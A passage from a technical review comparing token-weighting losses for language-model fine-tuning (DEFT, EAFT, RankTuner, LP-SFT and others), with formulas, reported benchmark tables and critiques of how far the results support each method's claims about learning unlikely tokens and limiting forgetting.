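In practice TaiLr also has a minimum weight, because a model's probabilities are close to random early in training. A fixed setting, γ, controls the trade-off. The experiments cover synthetic data from a known distribution, machine translation, summarisation and long text generation, and the paper reports better generation quality than log-likelihood without a loss of diversity. The comparison methods include GOLD, whose basic weight is p. These tasks don't sort models by the strength of their priors, so they don't show how TaiLr would do on something like the puzzles.

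### Blending the endpoints and bounding the gradient

Spectrum-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (SAFT), presented at ICML in 2026 in *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment*, interpolates between log-likelihood and probability weighting and adjusts the balance according to the model's confidence. A constant blend is the simplest relative of this idea. If λ is the share of the linear-probability loss, the token weight is

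(1 − λ + λp)(1 − p)

so with equal shares even the least likely token keeps half its log-likelihood weight. Such a blend can't stall on rare tokens the way any fixed α above zero can, though it keeps the same half weight on very unlikely mistakes.

According to its lay summary, SAFT filters out erroneous data while keeping a strong signal for steps that are difficult but correct. A rule based only on p, the model's probability for the demonstrated token, can't do this, because it would give the same weight to a mistake and an unfamiliar correct step that both have p = 0.01. The abstract reports state-of-the-art results on mathematical reasoning, better generalisation to other tasks and good results on general conversation. It doesn't mention a tuned α or a task that the base model almost never solves.

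*Don't Force the Fit*, an oral presentation at the same conference, proposes the Bounded Log-Likelihood Loss (BLL), which has no setting to choose. BLL bounds the gradient contributions of low-probability tokens and is meant to preserve ordinary behaviour elsewhere. "Bounded" must refer to the slope of −log p with respect to p, since the gradient with respect to a logit is bounded even under log-likelihood. To illustrate with a formula that isn't BLL's own, a loss could follow −log p down to a cut-off c and continue below it as a straight line with slope −1/c. The token weight below the cut-off would then be p(1 − p)/c, which goes to zero as p does, much like TaiLr's.

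BLL's lay summary compares standard training to failing a student who solves a problem by a correct but different method. The identity shows that a loss that depends only on p can take less probability away from the alternative method than standard training does, but can never add any, because the rest of its target is the model's own distribution. BLL's abstract reports improvements on reasoning benchmarks across several model sizes. For rare behaviours, a loss that depends only on p would give the deciding word of a refusal the same weight as an equally unlikely but unimportant adverb.

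### Letting the model's state choose α

Wang and colleagues argue in their February 2026 paper that no constant α can both teach unfamiliar tokens and suppress conflicting ones. They propose two rules that set α separately at each position. One, which they call the Cayley transform after the formula they borrow, uses only the demonstrated token's probability:

α = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p))

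This is near 0 for unlikely tokens and near 1 for likely ones, so the loss is supposed to move from log-likelihood to linear probability as the model learns.

One weakness of the rule is that the loss gives every token nearly its log-likelihood weight. The exponent α matters most when p is small, but the rule sets α close to zero there. The rule makes α large only when p is close to 1, where p^α is also close to 1 whatever the exponent. The factor p^α therefore never falls below about 0.89. In the earlier batch of 80 likely and 20 unlikely tokens, the unlikely ones would supply 81% of the total weight, compared with 82% under log-likelihood.

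DEFT, the paper's main proposal, instead sets α to Σ p_i² and treats it as a constant when differentiating, so two tokens with the same p can get different weights. If the demonstrated token has p = 0.01 and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many tokens, α is almost zero and the weight is 0.99. If one other token has the remaining 0.99, α is 0.98 and the weight is 0.01.

The experiments used the same mathematics, medical and puzzle tasks as Li and colleagues. The figures are average accuracies in percent, or exact matches for the puzzles.

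| Task | Base model | Log-likelihood | Linear probability | Cayley | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.03 | 10.38 | 11.35 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 10.80 | 18.30 | 16.44 | 18.19 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.80 | 32.14 | 26.01 | 30.35 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.46 | 35.84 | 34.95 | 36.55 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41.03 | 38.32 | 39.89 | 39.91 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.21 | 49.77 | 51.48 | 52.00 |
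| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.98 | 36.38 | 35.39 | 37.45 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.70 | 34.03 | 34.91 | 34.28 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.56 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 42.97 |

On mathematics, DEFT keeps most or all of the linear-probability loss's advantage. In medicine, it beats log-likelihood on two of the four models, fewer than the "most cases" that Wang and colleagues claim. The puzzle result for Qwen2.5-7B is what an intermediate loss should produce. Unlike most of these methods, DEFT has been tested where the model's prior is weak.

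That puzzle result is less impressive than it looks. Log-likelihood reached only 0.78% here, probably because of the training settings, whereas Li and colleagues reached 35.20% with it on the same kind of puzzle and the same model. Every non-zero score except a single 0.01 also matches a whole number of correct answers out of 128, so LLaMA-3.2-3B's 3.91% may be five solved puzzles.

The Cayley results on mathematics are harder to explain, because changing token weights by at most 11% shouldn't add nine points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or eleven on the 7-billion-parameter model. Either the code differs from the published formula or something else varied between the runs. Until someone resolves this, there is little reason to trust the smaller differences in the table.

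Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixed instruction dataset, where a per-position rule can help most because no single prior strength describes the data. DEFT averaged 24.04%, against 23.23% for the linear-probability loss and 22.26% for log-likelihood. DEFT was best on the general tasks, and the linear-probability loss was best on mathematics.

For rare behaviours, DEFT's use of the full distribution can help or hurt. A model that is unsure how to open its answer will learn a new opening about as fast as under log-likelihood. But if the model is almost certain to comply with a dangerous request, DEFT shrinks the gradient on the first token of a refusal about as much as the linear-probability loss does. This shrinking also protects existing knowledge from contradictory data, which is the main reason for using entropy-based losses.

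### Selecting tokens with ProFit

ProFit, the thresholded log-likelihood loss by Liu and colleagues, replaces the gradual weight with one that switches at a probability τ, so the demonstrated token's share in the identity is either 1 or 0.

Training recomputes the switch from the current model, so a skipped token, which contributes no gradient of its own, can return if learning on other tokens raises its probability above τ. Conflicting updates can also push a token from just above τ to below it, and it then stops contributing a gradient. The formula divides by the full length of the response, including the skipped tokens, so a response with many unlikely tokens has less influence on the batch than one with few.

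Liu and colleagues sampled 8 answers per question, or 32 on the AIME. Besides log-likelihood and DFT, they tested a method that trains only on tokens where the model's entropy is high, nearly the opposite of ProFit's selection. On Qwen3-4B-Base this method averaged 39.57%, almost 13 points below ProFit. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 26.98%, within 0.3 points of both ProFit and training on every token. The choice of tokens evidently made almost no difference to that model's average.

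The threshold is fixed for the run. General instruction data may contain unfamiliar material, but the benchmarks don't include a skill that the base model lacks. A threshold would discard most of the data for such a skill.

### Which losses still teach unlikely tokens

The next table compares token weights at the same probabilities. The last column gives the first token's share of the total weight in the earlier 20-token refusal, where the first token starts at probability 0.001 and the others at 0.9.

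| Loss | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | First token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 34% |
| Cayley | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 36% |
| DEFT, rest spread thinly | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 36% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Equal blend of the two endpoints | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 22% |
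| α = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.7% |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| DEFT, one confident rival | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06% |
| Linear probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06% |
| Log-likelihood, p > 0.2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0% |

All of these losses treat a token with probability 0.9 almost identically. They differ in how quickly the weight falls as the probability drops below about 0.5, and the parameter setting can matter more than the choice of loss. With γ = 0.001 instead of 0.1, TaiLr would give the refusal's first token a weight of 0.50, the same as α = 0.1 gives.

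Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* all compare their methods with α = 0 and α = 1, but none includes a fixed α in between. If DEFT beats both endpoints, its advantage may come from adapting α to each token, or simply from using intermediate values. DEFT's average α was much higher on mathematics than on the puzzles, so an easy control would be to fix α at, say, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for the puzzles. Li and colleagues already advise developers to sweep several losses, so an adaptive rule needs to beat the best fixed α from such a sweep.

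### Giving the rest of the target to a teacher

The losses so far change only the demonstrated token's share. TARGET-SFT, the method proposed alongside the target identity, keeps the linear-probability loss's share, p, and changes where the rest goes. It uses a distribution proportional to

(model's probability)^(1−η) × (teacher's probability)^η

where the teacher is usually the official instruction-tuned version of the same model and η is between 0 and 1. When the demonstrated token is unlikely, most of the target now comes from this mixture of model and teacher. This gives the loss a way to treat a mistake and an unfamiliar correct token differently, provided the teacher knows which is which.

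The experiments compare TARGET-SFT with both endpoints and with distillation, which here means a constant mixture of the teacher's distribution and the demonstrated token.

| Data | Base model | Better endpoint | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.20 | 17.81 | 26.93 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.33 | 25.76 | 39.49 |
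| OpenR1-Math | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.23 | 24.99 | 31.41 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.00 | 25.32 | 41.24 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.55 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.47 | 33.90 | 37.69 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.41 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.31 | 38.71 | 39.30 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

TARGET-SFT has the highest average in all ten cases, including those where log-likelihood was the better endpoint. Its lead over the better endpoint ranges from 0.2 to 9 points. The largest lead, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1-Math, isn't a fair comparison because TARGET-SFT and distillation were sampled at temperature 0.7 with the least likely tokens cut off, while the two endpoints were sampled at temperature 1.0. TARGET-SFT also has a choice of three values of η. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on NuminaMath, these gave between 34.30% and 38.05%, all higher than with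 the linear-probability loss.

Part of the gain must come from the teacher's knowledge, which the other losses don't have. But an ablation on OpenR1-Math suggests that the teacher alone isn't enough. With the best constant weight on the teacher's part of the target, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 39.10%, practically the same as with the linear-probability loss and no teacher. Giving the teacher more weight as the demonstrated token became less likely raised this to 41.24%. The results omit the instruction-tuned teachers' own scores, so a developer who already has such a model can't tell from them whether the fine-tuned one is any better.

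None of the ten cases has a weak prior, but the formula can be used to estimate what would happen to a rare behaviour. Suppose the base model gives a refusal's first token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5. With η = 1, the token's weight is about 0.5. If compliance is the only alternative, the weight with η = 0.5 is about 0.03, which is still about thirty times the weight under the linear-probability loss. To save memory, the experiments stored only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. If the demonstrated token isn't among them and the training code treats its teacher probability as zero, the target for that token equals its current probability, so its weight is zero.

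## Using the model's uncertainty to protect what it already knows

Even without a teacher, a loss can treat an unlikely token differently depending on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. A demonstrated token may have a probability of 0.05 because the text could continue in many ways, or because the model gives most of the probability to a different token. DEFT uses this difference to set its exponent. Other methods from 2026 use it mainly to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

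### Two tokens with the same probability

Suppose the demonstrated token has p = 0.05 in two contexts. In the open context, 19 other tokens have 0.05 each. In the confident context, one other token has the remaining 0.95. The entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, is 3.00 in the open context and 0.20 in the confident one. A loss that depends only on p gives the demonstrated token the same weight in both contexts, 0.95 under log-likelihood and 0.0475 under the linear-probability loss.

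Real text contains many contexts where several next tokens are plausible. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an algebra solution that continues "Now, divide both sides". After "Now,", the model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of one third each. When the model split its probability almost evenly over about ten tokens, it was usually predicting a digit in a date, ID number or web address.

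The same push on the demonstrated token affects the alternatives differently in the two contexts. With free logits and a learning rate of 1, one log-likelihood step in the open context raises the demonstrated token's probability from 0.05 to 0.13 and lowers each alternative's only from 0.05 to 0.046. In the confident context, the demonstrated token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.26 and the rival's falls from 0.95 to 0.74. A real network makes this change through parameters it also uses in other contexts, so the rival may become less likely where it was right.

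Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call unlikely tokens in low-entropy contexts "confident conflicts" and consider them the main cause of forgetting. In their example, a model predicts "ball" with high confidence for a picture labelled "truncated icosahedron". They found a cluster of such tokens in fine-tuning data but not in text sampled from the model, which may help explain why RL causes less forgetting. The conflicts were largely specific names such as "Jayden", rare terms and noise.

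In the confident context, the downward push is concentrated on one established prediction. This explains the damage better than their account, which is that gradients are very large when the model is confident and smaller when it is uncertain. For a given p, their account is mostly wrong. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is 0.95 in both contexts, and the length of the whole logit gradient is 1.34 in the confident context and 0.97 in the open one. The ratio of the two lengths can never exceed √2.

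### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

Diao and colleagues first tested the idea by skipping tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. To show that conflicts cause the forgetting, they would also need to skip an equal number of unlikely tokens with high entropy, since the harm could come from unlikely tokens in general.

Their proposed method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight. It multiplies each token's log-likelihood loss by

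H₂₀ / log 20

where H₂₀ is the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens. The factor is 1 in the open context and 0.07 in the confident one. The code should treat it as a constant. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the model more certain of the rival, because the product of the entropy and −log p goes to zero as p does.

The factor doesn't depend on which token the demonstration contains. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.95 and another token 0.05, the factor is again 0.07, although there is no conflict. EAFT therefore moves weight from confident positions to uncertain ones, but within the confident positions the conflicts dominate as much as they do under log-likelihood. EAFT also gives a factor of 0.77 to a random digit with ten equally likely values, which there is no reason to memorise.

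The main experiment used 19,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. The next table gives the average mathematics score and the average score on three general tests: MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and CLUEWSC (resolving Chinese pronouns). TALR is a token-reweighting method by Lin and colleagues, and the KL penalty discourages drift from the original model.

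| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GLM4-9B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 / 81.1 | 34.5 / 76.6 | 43.8 / 84.8 |
| Log-likelihood | 69.4 / 76.5 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 66.5 / 81.6 |
| Log-likelihood with KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 36.7 / 70.5 | 53.6 / 80.9 |
| DFT | 63.5 / 78.1 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 55.3 / 80.7 |
| TALR | 64.4 / 76.2 | 40.0 / 71.5 | 59.5 / 79.9 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 39.4 / 72.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

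EAFT has the best general average for all three models and stays within a point of log-likelihood on mathematics. DFT causes more forgetting than log-likelihood in two of the three models, so giving unlikely tokens little weight doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

The evidence is narrower than the averages suggest. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, over 90% of EAFT's advantage over log-likelihood on general benchmarks comes from CLUEWSC, where EAFT scores 83.7 and log-likelihood scores 74.5. On MMLU, their scores differ by 0.1.

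In medicine, EAFT matched log-likelihood on the target tests (73.7 against 73.6) and kept a higher general average (84.5 against 81.3, down from 86.1 before training). On tool use, log-likelihood raised the target score from 60.5 to 61.4. EAFT raised it to 60.8, only a third of that small gain, though Diao and colleagues call this highly competitive. The general average still fell by 3.6 points with EAFT, compared with 6.3 with log-likelihood.

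### Probability-entropy calibration

Yu, Wei and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion about confident conflicts. They consider a confident wrong answer, such as 5 where the demonstration gives 6, a critical mistake that training should correct. They want training to put less emphasis on words that a synonym could replace.

Their method, RankTuner, compares the demonstrated token's rank R in the model's predictions with the expected rank E, which is the average rank of a token sampled from the model. In the confident context, R is 2 and E is 1.05, so the model did worse than it expected to. In the open context, E is 10.5, so a rank of 10 is unremarkable. The weight is

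2^(1/log₂(E + 1) − 1/log₂(R + 1))

which is 1.26 in the confident context and about 1 in the open one.

The training code uses an approximation that gives much larger weights. It replaces 1/R with p and E with a lower bound s computed from the model's distribution. With entropy H in bits, s is 2^H/4 + 1 if H is at least 2, and otherwise 2 minus the highest token probability. The weight becomes

(p·s)^(−K), with K = 1/[log₂(ξ + 1)]²

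where ξ is the larger of R and s. The substitution relies on R being at most 1/p, but here R is 2 and 1/p is 20. As a result, the weight for the confident conflict is 3.2 instead of 1.26. For mathematics, Yu, Wei and colleagues also multiply the weight by p, as in DFT.

This table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the log-likelihood loss in the two contexts and for a correct prediction with p = 0.95 and one rival.

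| Method | Open, p = 0.05 | Confident rival, p = 0.05 | Confident and correct, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| EAFT | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DEFT | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| RankTuner, general data | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| RankTuner, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

They trained on 10,000 NuminaMath problems and sampled 16 answers per test problem at temperature 1.0. The percentages below are averages of their scores over the five benchmarks, first for one attempt and then for at least one success in 16 attempts.

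| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.1 / 57.3 | 33.1 / 57.7 |
| Log-likelihood | 23.4 / 57.2 | 25.1 / 56.0 |
| EAFT | 24.0 / 55.7 | 26.2 / 59.9 |
| DFT | 34.6 / 53.8 | 38.6 / 56.7 |
| TALR | 37.5 / 59.9 | 39.2 / 63.4 |
| RankTuner | 37.3 / 63.3 | 40.7 / 66.3 |

Most of RankTuner's advantage with one attempt comes from the factor p, since DFT is within three points of it. The rank-based weight matters more with 16 attempts, where it adds over nine points to DFT's score on both models. DFT reduced entropy more than any other method when Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated answers, while RankTuner stayed closest to the untuned model. RankTuner also beat a power loss with α = 0.5 on two benchmarks, so an intermediate exponent alone doesn't explain its gain.

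These results provide little evidence about forgetting. Yu, Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions. RankTuner reached 53.6%, log-likelihood 42.3% and DFT 26.5%. But the untuned model scored 13.5%, well below chance, so answer format probably accounts for much of the improvement.

### Keeping the alternatives in order

EAFT and RankTuner change how hard the loss pushes on the demonstrated token. Local-preserving fine-tuning (LP-SFT) keeps the full log-likelihood push and adds a penalty for disturbing the other tokens. At each position, it takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, removes the demonstrated one if it is among them, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It does the same with the current model's probabilities for those tokens. The loss is

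−log p + μ·KL(base ‖ current)

where KL is the divergence between the two rescaled distributions and μ is usually 1.

Suppose the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.2 and three alternatives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If training raises the demonstrated token to 0.92, the penalty is zero as long as the alternatives keep their proportions, at 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. The penalty's gradient on the demonstrated token's logit is always zero, so it never directly opposes raising that token's probability. In the confident context, LP-SFT therefore allows the demonstrated token to completely replace the alternative that had 0.95. It assumes that forgetting comes from losing plausible alternatives, whether or not the model was confident.

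Wang, Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions. The table includes GEM, which rewards varied output, and Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which penalises changes to the base model's whole distribution. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for Math500 and 0.8 for HumanEval+. The last column averages nine scores, including some not shown here.

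| Method | Math500, 1 attempt | Math500, 16 attempts | HumanEval+, 1 attempt | HumanEval+, 10 attempts | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.5 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 93.3 | 80.5 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood | 51.6 | 85.8 | 58.3 | 88.5 | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| DFT | 40.1 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 52.3 |
| EAFT | 51.0 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 89.2 | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| GEM | 47.9 | 85.8 | 55.8 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 57.4 |
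| ASFT | 54.6 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| LP-SFT | 64.2 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 65.3 |

LP-SFT causes the least forgetting, but it still leaves the model slightly worse on average than before fine-tuning. It has the highest average of the fine-tuned models in all 11 combinations of model and data. EAFT beats log-likelihood in only three of the 11, a much weaker result than Diao and colleagues reported. They started from instruction-tuned models and chose the checkpoint with the best average over their benchmarks, which may account for part of the difference.

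DFT's results suggest that the linear-probability loss reduces variety. Wang, Bi and colleagues took the alternatives to which the base model gave a probability of at least 0.05 and counted how many fell below 0.001 after fine-tuning. With training on the UltraFeedback chat data, about 70% did under DFT, compared with 4% to 13% under log-likelihood and 1% to 2% under LP-SFT. DFT's large drop on Math500 with 16 attempts is what one would expect from this loss of alternatives.

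DFT also did badly when they trained on NuminaMath alone, where Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found large gains. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 13.9% on Math500 with DFT and 31.7% with log-likelihood. The lower sampling temperature may explain part of the reversal, as in the greedy-decoding results from *InfoSFT*, but training for three passes over the data may also have contributed.

LP-SFT's protection limits improvement when the model has more to learn. In the same NuminaMath experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on Math500 after LP-SFT, about six points lower than after training with log-likelihood. The untuned model had scored 8.6%.

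Any link to the base model's predictions seems to provide much of the benefit. Qwen3-4B trained on UltraFeedback averaged 53.3 across nine scores with log-likelihood and 58.8 with LP-SFT. Versions of LP-SFT that kept the demonstrated token in the penalty, skipped the rescaling, or did both still averaged between 56.8 and 57.5. The base model's predictions can be stored in advance, which took 25 GPU-hours for a 72-billion-parameter model, on top of about 120 for training.

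### How much a smaller learning rate explains

A developer can also reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate instead of changing the loss. When Lin and colleagues tried this with ordinary SFT, the models kept much of their general ability, but it still declined in some cases. They therefore developed Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which reduces the loss on low-probability tokens. According to Yu, Wei and colleagues, TALR's exponent changes during training.

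TALR balanced new and old abilities better than FLOW, which reweights whole examples, and better than the standard remedies of L2 regularisation, LoRA and averaging the parameters of different models. No method removed the trade-off. Lin and colleagues recommend trying a small learning rate first, then TALR if the developer needs a better balance, which suggests that reweighting helps somewhat beyond what the smaller rate does.

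This is harder to say of EAFT, RankTuner or LP-SFT. Diao and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and Yu, Wei and colleagues at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Wang, Bi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵, except for the LoRA runs on their largest model. None of them tuned the rate separately for each loss, so the models trained with log-likelihood may have forgotten more than necessary.

This control matters most when the gain on the target task is small. In the EAFT experiments, training with log-likelihood improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by only 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.9 on tool use, after up to ten passes over the data. A smaller learning rate or a shorter run might keep such a small gain with much less forgetting. EAFT's result on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is more convincing because log-likelihood gained 22.7 points. EAFT kept all but one of those points and reduced the drop in general performance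 from 3.2 points to 1.1, though a smaller learning rate could plausibly have recovered part of that two-point difference.

The TALR comparisons also conflict. In Diao and colleagues' tests, TALR scored five to seven points below log-likelihood on mathematics for the two Qwen models, but in Yu, Wei and colleagues' tests, it scored 14 points above log-likelihood for both models. Diao and colleagues describe TALR as focusing on hard tokens, which is nearly the reverse of reducing the loss on unlikely ones, so the two teams may not have run the same method.

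### When the model is confidently wrong

EAFT protects confident predictions on the assumption that they represent knowledge. That assumption fails when a confident prediction is wrong and the demonstration corrects it. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would hinder updates to outdated facts and protect confident hallucinations.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.999 to the former holder of an office and 0.001 to the current one. EAFT multiplies the loss on the correct name by about 0.003. If the logits are free parameters and the steps are small, the correct name needs about 4 units of training to reach probability 0.5 under log-likelihood, 230 under EAFT and 500 under the linear-probability loss. RankTuner's weight for general data starts at about 16, so the model learns the correction faster than under log-likelihood, but it would learn a wrong name in the training data just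 as fast.

Any weight computed only from the model's current distribution and the demonstrated token has this problem. If the model is 99.9% sure of a right answer and the demonstration is wrong, the probability and entropy can be the same as when the model is equally sure of a wrong answer and the demonstration is right.

The mathematics experiments are a poor test of corrections, because the model's wording can differ from a correct solution's without either being wrong. Still, there is evidently something worth learning at positions where the model is confident. When Diao and colleagues skipped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 65.6% on mathematics, below both EAFT's 69.3% and the untuned model's 68.3%.

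For questions with a single right answer, a developer can estimate whether to trust the model or the demonstration when they disagree. Suppose the model is right in 95% of the cases where it is confident, the demonstrations are right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then only the model is right in 1.9% of cases (0.95 × 0.02), and only the demonstration is right in 4.9% (0.05 × 0.98). When exactly one of them is right, it is the demonstration 72% of the time, so suppressing demonstrations that conflict with the model would mostly block corrections. If only 90% of the demonstrations are right, that 72% falls to 32%, and protecting the model's confident answers makes more sense.
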